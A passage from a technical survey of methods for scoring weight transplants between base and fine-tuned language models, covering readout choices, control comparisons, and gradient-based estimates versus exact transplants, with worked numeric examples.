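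The task is to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs once. Early in training, the models for a time assign a higher probability to the repeated name, John. In the smallest of the three main models (160M parameters), one attention head later learns to suppress the repeated name. The share of its attention that goes from the end of the sentence to the second "John" rises from less than 1% at the early checkpoint to 93% at the final one.

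Dahiya and Blondin found this head by replacing each head's output in the final model with an average and seeing which replacement reduced performance most. Because they did not choose the head for its transplant score, the restoration effect is free of the selection problem in *Beyond Learning*. They then copied the head's query, key, value and output weights and its own biases into the early checkpoint, whereas Sun and colleagues copy only the query and output weights. Dahiya and Blondin repeated the experiment with the corresponding heads of the 410M and 1B models.

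Their main metric is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. They also report accuracy, the proportion of prompts on which this difference is positive.

| Pythia model | Logit difference: early → transplanted | Final checkpoint | Share of logit gap closed | Accuracy: early → transplanted | Share of accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 → 0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% | 31.7% → 68.7% | at least 54% |
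| 410M | −0.702 → 1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% | 29.3% → 89.3% | at least 85% |
| 1B | −0.543 → 0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% | 36.3% → 81.0% | at least 70% |

For the 160M model, the gain is 0.849 + 0.753 = 1.602 and the gap is 3.790 + 0.753 = 4.543, so the share of the gap closed is 35.3%. The last column assumes that the final checkpoint answers every prompt correctly. If its accuracy is lower, the gap is smaller and the share is higher.

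The transplant looks modest in logits and large in accuracy because accuracy depends only on whether the logit difference is above zero. Suppose the early model has logit differences of −1.0, −0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 on four invented prompts, and the final model has 3.5 on each. The early model gets one prompt right and the final model gets all four. A transplant that adds 1.2 to each early difference makes all four positive, so accuracy rises from 25% to 100% and the whole accuracy gap closes. The average logit difference rises from −0.5 to 0.7, which closes only 30% of the gap to 3.5. Closing the rest would make the model more confident in answers that are already right.

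Measured in probabilities, the transplant closes 58% of the gap. Before the transplant, the logit difference of −0.753 means that the correct name is about half as likely as the repeated one. After the transplant, at 0.849, it is 2.3 times as likely, and at the end of training, at 3.790, it is 44 times as likely. If the model had to choose between the two names on a prompt with exactly these values, its probability of choosing the correct one would be 32%, 70% and 98%, respectively.

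Once most answers are right, the logit difference can change a lot with little change in accuracy. When Dahiya and Blondin added eight more heads to the transplant in the 410M model, all of which promote the correct name, the share of the logit gap closed rose from 67.9% to 88.1%, but accuracy rose only from 89.3% to 93.3%. In the final 1B model, replacing the suppressing head's output with an average roughly halved the logit difference, from 3.226 to 1.634, while accuracy stayed at 99.3%.

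Multiplying a readout by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves the restoration effect unchanged, since both constants cancel out in the ratio. Turning logits into probabilities, or into right and wrong answers, stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, which changes the effect. The logit difference is better for comparing components because it doesn't level off near 100%, while accuracy is closer to what a user would notice. It is best to report both, along with the raw scores.

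T / B and T / E also depend on where zero is. For the 160M model, T / B would be 0.849 / −0.753 = −1.13, which is meaningless. These ratios therefore suit only readouts that start at a true zero.

Accuracy in this experiment also measures only whether the model gives the correct name a higher probability than one other name. At the 160M model's early checkpoint, the most likely next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts. The rise to 68.7% therefore shows that the transplant reversed which name was more likely on many prompts, but not that the model would write the correct name.

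### Controls

To interpret a restoration effect of 0.35, one needs to know what other slices would have scored. The simplest comparison is with random slices of equal size. Liao and colleagues compared the value and output weights with ten random subsets of the fine-tuned weights. Each subset had as many weights in each layer as the value and output weights did, in total about a sixth of the weights that fine-tuning had changed. They made this comparison in five settings, which covered the charts, photographs of flowers and aircraft, and satellite images. The random subsets closed between 0.26 and 0.61 of the gap in loss, and the value and output weights closed between 0.48 and 0.82.

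The chosen weights beat all ten random subsets in every setting, so the choice of weights mattered. But a random sixth of the changes can also score 0.5 in some settings, so that score alone doesn't show that the chosen weights are special.

Dahiya and Blondin compared their single head with a control group of eight other heads, also copied from the final checkpoint. The group closed −4.7% of the logit gap in the 160M model, 10.7% in the 410M model and 5.9% in the 1B model. The control had the advantage of containing eight times as many weights as the single head, but the disadvantage of being drawn without the twenty heads that most directly promote the correct name. The comparison rules out the possibility that copying any well-trained heads would have the same effect, which is a concern when the expert is the same model much later in training. But a single group per model doesn't show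 how much such scores vary.

In another experiment, they checked the heads that copy the repeated name against 200 control groups of heads from the same layers with similar attention patterns and outputs, replacing each group's activations in turn. In the released 160M model, the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.092 and the best control group by 0.056. In a separately trained 160M model, the selected heads improved it by 0.319 and the best control group by 0.316. With only one or two control groups, the second result would probably have looked as clear as the first.

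Slices with equal numbers of weights may still differ in how much training changed them. Suppose training changed each of the 9,216 weights in a neuron of interest by 0.002, and each of the 9,216 weights in a randomly chosen neuron by 0.0005. Transplanting the first neuron then makes a change four times as large as transplanting the second. The second control is therefore a slice that training changed by about the same amount. A common measure of this change is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Δθ in the slice, which is 0.192 for the first neuron and 0.048 for the second. For each neuron of interest, researchers can draw controls from neurons in the same layer with a similar value.

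Liao and colleagues matched the number of weights and the layer, but not the size of the change. Their value and output weights may have done better partly because fine-tuning had changed them more. Matching the size of the change as well would test whether a slice does better than expected for how much it changed. A slice that fails this test could still be important, since training may have changed its weights so much because the capability depends on them.

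Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the output of the suppressing head in the early checkpoint by up to 16, without copying anything. In the 160M model, this only raised the logit difference from −0.753 to −0.535, closing about 5% of the gap, so the head's output was not simply correct but too weak. They also copied activations from the final checkpoint, once for the suppressing head and once for a head whose output was about equally large. The first improved the logit difference by 0.583 and the second by 0.013. The two heads were matched on the size of their outputs, not of their weight changes, but the result still makes it less likely that the effect of the transplant is only a matter of size.

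The third control is an unrelated task on which the expert also outperforms the base model. If a slice closes 40% of the gap in both writing capital letters and arithmetic, it probably carries a general improvement, such as attending to the request at all. Researchers should also test something the base model already does well, since a transplant can restore one ability and damage another.

Sun and colleagues come close to this control. They restored the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one formatting instruction and tested the model on all six. Recovery was usually strongest on the instruction used to select the neurons, but the model also recovered somewhat on the others. This suggests the neurons are partly specific to their instruction, but because all six instructions concern formatting, the test doesn't show whether restoring the neurons would also help with arithmetic or translation.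 Yoon and colleagues say that their transplanted models keep most of their existing abilities, but they tested them only on mathematics problems.

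## What counts as the capability returning

If the readout misses part of the capability, or responds to something else the expert learned, the restoration effect will be misleading however carefully researchers calculate the share of the gap closed. The instruction to answer entirely in capital letters is a useful test case because success is easy to define, yet the common readouts can still give different results.

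### Accuracy on whole answers

Sun and colleagues judge final behaviour with IFEval, a public benchmark of instructions that a program can check. For the capitals task, the program essentially looks for lower-case letters. This check is close to what the user asked for and does not depend on how the expert would have worded the answer.

A single lower-case word fails the whole answer. Suppose an answer has 200 words and each is in capitals with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 99.9%, 82% of answers pass. At 99%, only 13% do, and at 95%, fewer than one in 20,000. A transplant that took the base model from no words in capitals to 95% would have a restoration effect of almost zero. Real errors tend to cluster, so the numbers would be less extreme, but a slice can still restore most of the capitals and score zero. Single neurons rarely restore that much,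 so nearly all of them would score zero. Measuring the share of letters in capitals would reveal partial progress.

Accuracy can also overstate how much of the capability has returned. A model that answers every request with "OK" passes the capitals check, and so does one so badly damaged by a transplant that it repeats "THE THE THE". Researchers who rely on an automatic check should also read some of the answers.

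### Scores for the next token

Logits and probabilities change smoothly, so they register small effects. But they describe one token at a time, and someone has to decide which tokens to look at. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this decision by comparing the expert's probabilities for all possible next tokens with another model's:

KL(expert ‖ model) = sum over tokens of p_expert × ln(p_expert / p_model)

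It is zero if the model and the expert give every token the same probability, and it grows as the model gives less probability to tokens to which the expert gives high probability.

In the following invented example, a model can start its answer with one of only three words. The expert tends to start with "SURE". The "capitals transplant" makes the base model write in capitals but does not give it this tendency. The "style transplant" transfers some of the tendency and little else.

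| | Base | Expert | Capitals transplant | Style transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "SURE" | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "THE" | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "The" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Probability of starting in capitals | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Share of this gap closed | | | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Logit of "THE" minus logit of "The" | −2.42 | 1.10 | 2.92 | −3.37 |
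| Share of this gap closed | | | 1.52 | −0.27 |
| KL divergence from the expert | 2.90 | 0 | 2.68 | 0.73 |
| Share of this gap closed | | | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The capitals transplant starts in capitals exactly as often as the expert, but it closes only 8% of the gap in KL divergence because it almost never outputs "SURE". The style transplant closes 75% of that gap, although it starts in capitals less than half the time. KL divergence measures how closely a model matches the expert in every respect, including stylistic habits such as saying "SURE".

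The logit difference ranks the two transplants correctly, but it gives the style transplant a negative score because it doesn't count "SURE", which is also a valid way to start an answer in capitals. The loss on a written reference answer has a similar weakness. If the reference begins with "THE", a model that assigns more probability to "SURE" gets a higher loss, even though the choice between the two words has nothing to do with the instruction.

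None of these numbers measures what happens after the first word. Averaging over the later tokens of an expert's answer doesn't fully solve this, because the model then sees text already in capitals, and even a base model will probably continue in capitals.

### A state inside the model

Researchers can also look for the internal signal that precedes the behaviour. If a recognisable feature appears in the residual stream whenever the expert is about to answer in capitals, they can measure how much of that feature a transplant brings back. This measure is sensitive to small changes and, unlike accuracy, has a gradient. It also takes less compute, because the model only has to process the prompt, whereas Sun and colleagues let the models generate up to 512 tokens per answer in their accuracy tests.

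The signal could return without the behaviour. If the base model's later layers don't respond to the signal, the answer would stay in lower case even with a restoration effect of 1. A transplant near the end of the network could also change the answer without changing the earlier signal, by directly raising the logits of capitalised words.

### How the choice changed activation-patching results

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* shows that these differences matter in practice. In one test, GPT-2 XL completed facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" from corrupted prompts, with MLP outputs restored at different positions in the subject. The paper reports the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to the total effect at its middle tokens. When the prompt was corrupted by swapping in another subject, the ratio was 4.33 using the probability of the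 right answer and 1.22 using the logit difference. With random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two metrics disagreed about which position mattered more.

Another experiment tested GPT-2 small on choosing between two names, a task where two of its attention heads make the correct name less likely. In the corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. The researchers counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect, which meant a drop of about 0.027. One of the two heads caused a drop of 0.022 and went undetected. Using the logit difference, which has no lower limit, the researchers detected both heads.

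The same problem would affect transplants scored by accuracy. The base models in *Weight Patching* often start close to zero on the strict check, so transplanting a slice that works against writing in capitals can lower their accuracy by almost nothing. Searching by accuracy could therefore find slices that help, but would hardly detect slices that hinder.

The paper recommends the logit difference, partly because a component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't affect it. It also considers KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits, since it covers the whole output distribution. Neither recommendation carries over directly to transplants. The logit difference needs two competing answers, which an open-ended request does not have. KL divergence is a problem because an expert differs from its base model in everything it learned in post-training, so the metric would include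 many more differences unrelated to the capability than it does in activation patching, where both runs use the same model and their outputs differ only because of the prompts.

### How Weight Patching builds its readout

Sun and colleagues chose an internal state as their main readout. They call the direction they look for an anchor, and they construct it with an existing procedure for extracting and steering along such directions:

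1. Pair each prompt that contains the instruction with a copy that leaves it out. For example, "Describe Lisbon. Answer in capital letters" goes with "Describe Lisbon".
2. Run both prompts through the expert and record the residual stream after each candidate layer, always at the same designated token position.
3. Subtract the state without the instruction from the state with it, and average the differences over all pairs. This gives one direction per layer.
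4. Add each layer's direction to the base model's state at that layer and see how much of the behaviour returns. This is called steering. The layer at which steering works best becomes the anchor layer.
5. To score a transplant, give the transplanted model a prompt with the instruction and measure how similar its state at the anchor layer is to the direction.

In symbols, with z for the state after layer l at the chosen position and N for the number of pairs, the third step is

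v(l) = (1/N) × sum over pairs of [z(l, with instruction) − z(l, without instruction)]

Sun and colleagues used 434 samples to extract the direction for capitals and between 406 and 483 for the other tasks. Averaging over so many pairs removes most of what is specific to Lisbon or any other subject, because both prompts in a pair share it.

The direction still reflects everything that differs between the two prompts, including differences unrelated to the behaviour, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example. Here the prompts also differ in whether they contain any formatting instruction and whether the word "capital" appears. To see what the directions contain, Sun and colleagues converted them into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. In Llama-3.2-3B, the highest-scoring tokens for the capitals task in the middle layers are mostly unrelated fragments, which they take as a sign that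 the direction is more than a trace of the prompt's wording. In Llama-2-13B, however, the highest-scoring tokens around the anchor layer include "capital" and "caps", so the evidence is mixed.

Such traces may have little effect on the gap between the two models' scores, because the base model receives the same instruction. If the word "capital" raises both scores, most of the increase cancels out. A stricter design would replace the instruction with a request for lower-case letters instead of removing it. Both prompts would then contain a formatting instruction, so the difference between them would be more specific to capitals.

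### Projection or cosine similarity

Sun and colleagues describe the readout as a "similarity" without giving a formula. The word usually means cosine similarity, but they also refer to the readout's "vector-projection logic". A projection measures how far the state extends along the direction. Cosine similarity divides that projection by the state's length, so it measures how closely the state points in that direction.

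The restoration effect can depend on which one they used. Suppose a state has only two entries and the direction runs along the first:

| | State | Length | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2.5, 6) | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Expert | (8, 6) | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Transplanted | (5, 12) | 13 | 5 | 0.38 |

The transplant doubles the projection, which closes 45% of the gap. But it also doubles the other entry, so the state's direction does not change, and the restoration effect measured by cosine similarity is zero.

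The choice of measure probably matters little for a single neuron, since one neuron hardly changes the length of a state with 3,072 entries. It could matter more when researchers transplant thousands of neurons together. Anyone repeating the experiment should state which measure they use.

### Testing the direction by steering

Steering provides the main evidence that the anchor has something to do with behaviour. For each prompt, Sun and colleagues measure the base model's projection and add just enough of the direction to reach the expert's average on prompts with the instruction:

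amount added = expert's average projection − base model's projection on this prompt

If the expert's average were 8 in the example above, they would add 5.5 to the base model's 2.5. They then let the steered model write its answer and calculate the correction rate. This is the restoration effect with steering instead of a transplant, and with strict accuracy as the readout.

Steering raises the projection to the expert's average, so the correction rate indicates how much of the behaviour returns when the internal signal is fully restored. If that rate were low, a model could score perfectly on the anchor and still recover little of the behaviour.

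The correction rate peaked in the middle-to-late layers for all six tasks in all three Llama models. Sun and colleagues used layer 17 of 28 as the default anchor in Llama-3.2-3B, layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of 40 in Llama-2-13B, which are about 61% to 68% of the way through the network. At the best layers, the steered base models came close to the experts' accuracy. The steered 3B model did slightly better than its expert at writing a title in the required format and at avoiding commas, and the steered 13B model did slightly better than its expert at writing titles.

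Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction captures the ability to follow the instruction more purely than the expert does, without conflicting signals. They may be right, but small advantages can also arise by chance, especially when researchers report the result from the best of many layers.

They extracted the directions from one half of the data and used the other half for steering and for locating components, so a direction could not succeed merely by fitting the test prompts. When they used the same data for both purposes, the maps of important components looked very similar. However, with only two halves, they probably chose the layer using some of the same prompts they used for later tests. This is unlikely to matter much, because the peaks fall in similar places across tasks and models.

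The steering test differs from a transplant in two ways. Steering changes the state along only one direction, whereas a transplant changes it along many, some of which could interfere with the behaviour. Steering also supplies the whole missing amount. A neuron that closes 5% of the gap in the anchor may not change any answers, since the later layers might respond only once the signal is strong enough. Steering with 5%, 25% and 50% of the missing amount would show how partial changes in the readout affect behaviour.

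### A different readout for the later layers

The anchor gives no useful score for components that come after it. A transformer computes its layers in order, so transplanting parameters into layer 25 cannot change the state after layer 17. Any component after the anchor would therefore have a restoration effect of exactly zero, even if the model could not write capitals without it.

For these components, Sun and colleagues use KL divergence from the expert's next-token probabilities, given the prompt and the answer so far. They put a minus sign in front of it so that higher values are better. The expert's divergence from itself is zero, which simplifies the restoration effect for a prompt to

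1 − KL(expert ‖ transplanted) / KL(expert ‖ base)

This score can never exceed 1. A transplanted model that follows the instruction better than the expert does still scores lower for differing from the expert. The style transplant problem also remains, since a late neuron that makes the model say "SURE" raises the score, as does one that makes it write in capitals. A high score for a late component therefore shows only that the component makes the output more like the expert's on prompts with the instruction, not that it carries out the instruction.

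Sun and colleagues checked the results with a second readout: they extracted a new direction at the final layer and measured similarity to it at that layer. The patterns were qualitatively similar. They also compared the similarity and KL readouts on the capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the 20 highest-ranked heads and 200 highest-ranked neurons were largely the same. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking is an artifact of one formula. But the comparison covers only one task in one model, and both readouts measure resemblance to the expert, so they could agree because they share a bias.

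### Resemblance to the expert

The expert supplies both the anchor direction and the value that counts as full recovery. One objection is that a transplant then scores well for making the base model's state more like the expert's, whether or not that state matters for the task. A base model that learned to write capitals through a different internal mechanism would score zero.

A measure that detects only this expert's way of writing capitals is appropriate for finding where training stored it. But the base model might write capitals in another way, which the measure would miss, so finding out whether it can now write them requires a test of its behaviour.

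Sun and colleagues have two answers. First, steering with the direction produces the behaviour in the base model, so the direction can't be just an incidental mark of the expert. Second, they transplant or remove groups of the components they find and check the model's responses with IFEval's strict accuracy, which doesn't use the expert's internal states. Both are good answers, but each group contains at least 1% of the heads or neurons, so the accuracy tests support the selection as a whole, while the score of any single neuron still rests on the anchor alone.

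A direct test of the objection would take the direction from a different source, such as the base model when examples in the prompt lead it to answer in capitals. If the same neurons scored highly on that direction, resemblance to this expert could not be the reason.

### Only six tasks had a usable direction

IFEval contains many more kinds of instruction than the six that Sun and colleagues kept:

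- writing entirely in capitals
- using no commas
- adding a title in double angle brackets
- dividing the answer into several sections
- putting the answer in quotation marks
- highlighting a given number of passages

For the remaining tasks, the directions were too weak to serve as a readout. Sun and colleagues say that they did not set out to improve the extraction method and that the anchor is a practical choice for these experiments. Weight Patching can use any readout, and a task without a usable direction might still have a good readout of another kind.

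The selection still limits what the results can show. A task could have been excluded because the procedure was too crude to find a working direction, or because the model has no single internal signal for that instruction, in which case it may handle the task quite differently. Sun and colleagues chose the six included tasks because each has a signal in the middle-to-late layers that is enough to bring back much of the behaviour. The finding that instruction following passes through such a signal therefore partly follows from the choice of tasks. It may hold for other simple formatting rules, but there is less reason to expect one direction at one position to capture all of a capability such as solving a mathematics problem, where the model has to do different things at different steps.

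## Scoring components one at a time: exact transplants and a gradient estimate

The most direct way to find the components that matter is to transplant each one separately and measure its restoration effect. Researchers first run the base model and the expert on the chosen prompts to get the gap. They then go through the heads and neurons one by one:

1. Save the base model's values for the component's slice and write the expert's values in their place.
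2. Run the prompts through the transplanted model and record the readout.
3. Calculate the restoration effect.
4. Put the saved values back and go on to the next component.

Without the fourth step, each score would include the effects of all the earlier transplants. Putting back saved values is safer than subtracting the parameter difference, because weights are usually stored at low precision and the subtraction would leave small rounding errors.

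### The cost of testing everything

Sun and colleagues timed this search on three RTX 4090 desktop graphics cards. The times are averages over their six formatting tasks. The last column is the total divided by the number of neurons.

| Model | Heads | Time for all heads | Neurons | Time for all neurons | Time per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 6 minutes | 229,376 | 90,830 s (25 hours) | 0.40 s |
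| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 18 minutes | 458,752 | 484,704 s (5.6 days) | 1.06 s |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 52 minutes | 552,960 | 1,766,161 s (20 days) | 3.19 s |

Testing every neuron is much harder than testing every head. The neuron search takes 19 times as long in Llama-2-13B as in Llama-3.2-3B, although the larger model has only 2.4 times as many neurons. Each run takes longer in a larger model, and Sun and colleagues also processed the 13B model's prompts one at a time instead of ten at a time, so a machine with more memory could probably finish in less than 20 days. The transplants don't depend on each other, so researchers could also divide them among many machines. On these three cards, though, a full neuron search for all six tasks in all three models would take more than five months.

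### Deriving the first-order score

A gradient lets us estimate the effect of a transplant without performing it. If the readout rises at a rate of 4 per unit of some weight, and training raised that weight by 0.01, then copying the weight should raise the readout by about 0.04. Summing these products over all the weights in a slice estimates the gain from transplanting the whole slice.

The mathematical basis is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. Let F be the readout on one prompt and Δ the parameter difference within the slice, with zeros everywhere else. Then

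F(base + Δ) = F(base) + Σ Δθₚ × ∂F/∂θₚ + ½ ΣΣ Δθₚ Δθ_q × ∂²F/∂θₚ∂θ_q + …

The sums run over the weights in the slice, and all derivatives are those at the base model. The first sum treats the readout as a straight line in every weight. The double sum corrects for curvature and for pairs of weights that affect each other, and the remaining terms do the same in finer detail. The first-order score keeps only the first sum and divides it by the gap:

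first-order score = average over prompts of [Σ Δθₚ × ∂F/∂θₚ / (E − B)]

This is the restoration effect with an estimated gain in place of the measured one.

The estimate is fast because one backward pass through the base model gives the gradient for all of its weights, and every component's score uses that same gradient. Multiplying the gradient by Δθ, entry by entry, gives one product per weight. The score of a head or neuron is the sum of its products divided by the gap. Each prompt therefore needs one forward and one backward pass through the base model, plus a run of the expert to measure the gap. The exact search needs a forward pass for every component on every prompt.

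Because the scores are sums, the first-order score of a group always equals the total of its members' scores, whereas exact transplant scores need not add up this way. Adding up the products for the whole model also gives a quick check on the estimate. Transplanting every weight turns the base model into the expert, so if the readout were a straight line, the total would equal the gap. A total far from the gap is a sign that the estimate is unreliable, though errors that cancel could also produce a total close to it.

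Attribution patching, an earlier method, applies the same approximation to activation patching. It multiplies the difference between an activation's two values by the gradient with respect to that activation. According to *SAGE* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in a network. The forward passes supply the two sets of activations, which differ from prompt to prompt, whereas Δθ is the same for all prompts.

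Attribution patching can be useful for ranking components even when its estimates of their effects are wrong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared attribution scores with exact activation patching and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. For one connection with a large error, the researchers moved the activation gradually from one value to the other and found that the effect levelled off along the way, so the initial slope exaggerated the total effect. Attribution patching was still better at finding circuits than some slower methods.

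### A neuron with two weights

The smallest possible SwiGLU neuron can show when the estimate works. It has one input, one gate weight, g, and one up weight, u. If the input always equals 1, the activation is SiLU(g) × u, which is also the readout in this example.

Training first makes a small change, raising g from 3 to 3.1 and u from 1 to 1.05. At the base model's values, the activation rises at a rate of 1.088 per unit of g and 2.858 per unit of u, so the estimated gain is 0.1 × 1.088 + 0.05 × 2.858 = 0.252. The true gain is 0.257, so the estimate is 2% too low.

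Now take the invented neuron from the discussion of slices, whose gate number went from −2 to 2 and whose up number went from 0.5 to 3:

| Weights copied | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gate only | −0.18 | 1.00 |
| Up only | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Both | −0.78 | 5.40 |

The estimate for the up weight is exact because the activation is proportional to u. The estimate for the gate weight fails because SiLU is curved. The estimate uses only the slight downward slope at −2, so it misses the function's steep rise above zero. Copying both weights adds a second error, because the first-order score omits the extra 5.0 that appears only when both weights change.

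With a gap of 10, this neuron would have a restoration effect of 0.54 but a first-order score of −0.08, so the score would make an important neuron appear to work slightly against the capability. This error is worrying because we would expect neurons like this one, almost silent in the base model and active in the expert, to carry a new capability.

If the two weights belonged to different components, exact transplants would have a similar problem. Transplanting each component alone would give gains of 1.00 and −0.60, and only a joint transplant would reveal the 5.40. Some evidence suggests that such joint effects occur in real models. Sun and colleagues found that disabling a relatively small set of early neurons in the expert could make its ability to write in capitals collapse abruptly, even though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

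Gradients can also understate the effect of changing an attention head. *AtP* (2024) found that many of the effects that attribution patching missed involved queries and keys, probably because attention was saturated: when a head gives nearly all or almost none of its attention to a token, a small change in the matching score barely changes that attention. In Dahiya and Blondin's experiment, one head's attention to the repeated name rose from less than 1% to 93%. If it started at exactly 1% and only the matching score for that name changed, a first-order estimate would predict a rise of just 7 percentage points. Head slices contain the query weights, so first-order scores for heads can have this error.

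*AtP* also describes errors from cancellation. A component can affect the readout both directly and through later components. If these effects have opposite signs, they can nearly cancel in the gradient, and a small error in either then greatly changes the score. The paper's remedies are to correct the estimates for queries and keys, and to repeat the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, which changes the balance between the two effects.

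### Agreement with exact transplants

Sun and colleagues compared the components that ranked highest by each method. The overlap is the share of components that appear on both lists.

| Model | Gradient time, heads | Overlap of top 20 heads | Gradient time, neurons | Overlap of top 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 s | 66.0% | 5.9 s | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 s | 67.5% | 5.2 s | 53.3% |
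| Llama-2-13B | 15.5 s | 66.0% | 28.0 s | 49.0% |

Scoring the neurons of the 13B model took 28 seconds with the gradient estimate and 20 days with exact transplants, a speed-up of about 63,000 times. The estimate needed 7% to 29% more memory than exact transplants.

These overlaps are far above chance. Two random lists of 1,000 neurons from Llama-2-13B would share about two neurons, and these shared about 490. But about 510 neurons on the estimated list don't belong there, and about 510 that do belong are missing. The overlap doesn't show how serious these mistakes are, because it treats a neuron ranked 1,100th instead of 900th the same as one ranked last instead of first.

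The decline from 80% to 49% may mean that the estimate gets worse in larger models, but there are other possible reasons. The top 1,000 neurons make up 0.44% of the total in the 3B model and only 0.18% in the 13B model, so the test is stricter for the larger model. Llama-2-13B also belongs to an older generation and was trained differently. A fairer comparison would use the same percentage of neurons in several sizes of one model family. Agreement is lowest where exact tests take the most compute, and there is little reason to assume that the estimate would do better in models with more than 13 billion parameters.

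If the gradient estimate picks the wrong neuron but the right layer, a map of which layers contain the important neurons will still be about right, but a claim that one particular neuron in the 13B model matters needs an exact transplant. The map could also be wrong if the errors were concentrated in certain layers, such as those with many neurons that are silent in the base model.

It is also not entirely clear what the comparison covered. Sun and colleagues write in their implementation notes that it used the top 10 MLP layers, but their results table refers to the top 1,000 neurons. The table gives averages over six tasks, but two lists of 20 heads must share a whole number of heads, so the six-task averages closest to 66.00% are 65.83% and 66.67%. An average over five tasks could be exactly 66%, and rounding or a different definition of overlap might also explain the figure.

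### Shortlists without exact checks

Sun and colleagues use the gradient estimate to rank all the components, then test the top-ranked ones with exact transplants. They stress that the estimate is for screening and that the causal evidence comes from the exact transplants.

In the appendix, however, they describe a different procedure for neurons. They used the estimated rankings directly to locate components, applied exact transplants mainly to heads, and ran exact neuron transplants only in limited cases to compare running times. For their restoration experiments, they took the top-ranked components without filtering or reranking them. Most of their findings about which neurons matter are therefore based on the first-order score, although the description of the method suggests otherwise.

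The restoration experiments are still not circular, because Sun and colleagues test the base model's answers after an exact transplant of the whole set of chosen neurons. A bad estimate could lead them to choose poor neurons, but it could not make those neurons restore the behaviour. The experiments don't test whether each neuron in the set contributes.

The missing step would have taken little compute. At the speeds in the first table, exact transplants of the top 1,000 neurons would take about 7 minutes in the 3B model, 18 minutes in the 8B model and 53 minutes in the 13B model. Even the top 5% of the 13B model's neurons, the largest share Sun and colleagues restored from a single ranking, would take about a day.

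Checking a shortlist removes neurons that don't belong on it, but can't recover those that the estimate left out. A longer list would help, especially if it included strongly negative estimates, since the neuron in the example had a sizable estimate with the wrong sign. Testing the 10,000 neurons with the largest estimates in either direction would take about nine hours in the 13B model. Randomly sampling the remaining neurons would be much less efficient. If the list missed 510 important neurons, a sample of 2,000 would contain about two of them.

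### Averaging gradients between the base model and the expert

Another remedy is to improve the estimate itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that attribution patching gives a low score wherever the gradient is close to zero, regardless of how much the activation matters. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the start and the end of the change. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes how the activation version averages gradients over mixtures of the two prompts' input embeddings. For a transplant, the natural path runs from the base model's weights to the expert's:

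integrated score = Σ Δθₚ × (average of ∂F/∂θₚ at base + α × Δθ, for several α from 0 to 1), divided by the gap

For the invented neuron, gradients at one eighth, three eighths, five eighths and seven eighths of the way give an estimated gain of 5.34, close to the true gain of 5.40. The single gradient gave −0.78, and four gradients at one quarter, one half, three quarters and the end give 7.82. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoints of the steps because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without requiring extra gradients.

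Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring without Forgetting*, applied integrated gradients to the weights of networks that repair damaged images. The starting network had learned only to reproduce its input, and the target network had learned to remove one kind of damage. They averaged the gradients at 50 mixtures of the two and added up the scores within each filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern. They then selected the highest-scoring layers and the highest-scoring filters within them. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) also applies integrated gradients to weights, when fine-tuning large models, because the gradient at a single moment can be too weak to show which weights matter. Both methods were meant to improve further training, so neither result shows how well such scores would predict a transplant's effect.

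Computing fifty gradients for the neurons of Llama-2-13B would take only about 23 minutes at the speed Sun and colleagues report. But the scores would have a different meaning, because all the weights move towards the expert together along this path, whereas a transplant moves one slice and leaves the rest of the base model in place. If the gate and up weights in the example belonged to different components, the integrated gains would be 4.70 for the gate and 0.70 for the up weight. Separate transplants give 1.00 and −0.60, so the up weight's score changes sign.

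Moving only one component's slice along the path would give its exact effect, but each component would then need its own series of gradients, which takes more compute than transplanting it. The shared path is more useful for shortlisting components because it can pick out those that matter only in combination. A component that training left unchanged still scores zero, because its Δθ is zero.

### Detecting unreliable estimates

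Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to predict which estimates are wrong. They calculate the second-order term of the Taylor expansion and divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate. A ratio far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a ratio near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. They correct the suspect estimates by adding the second-order term.

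For the invented neuron, the ratio is 0.91, a clear warning. But the correction moves the estimated gain from −0.78 to −1.49, even further from 5.40. Zhang and Wang expect the correction to fail like this when the change is large, so they then divide the change into smaller steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error in attribution patching came from how the rest of the network responded to a change, and hardly any came from the component's own nonlinearity. Correcting only for that nonlinearity gave worse estimates than making no correction. The invented neuron may therefore be a poor guide to where errors usually arise, because its readout is its own activation, with no later network to respond. But they changed activations, whereas copying a neuron's weights changes its gate and up columns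 together, so the neuron itself may contribute more of the error in a transplant.

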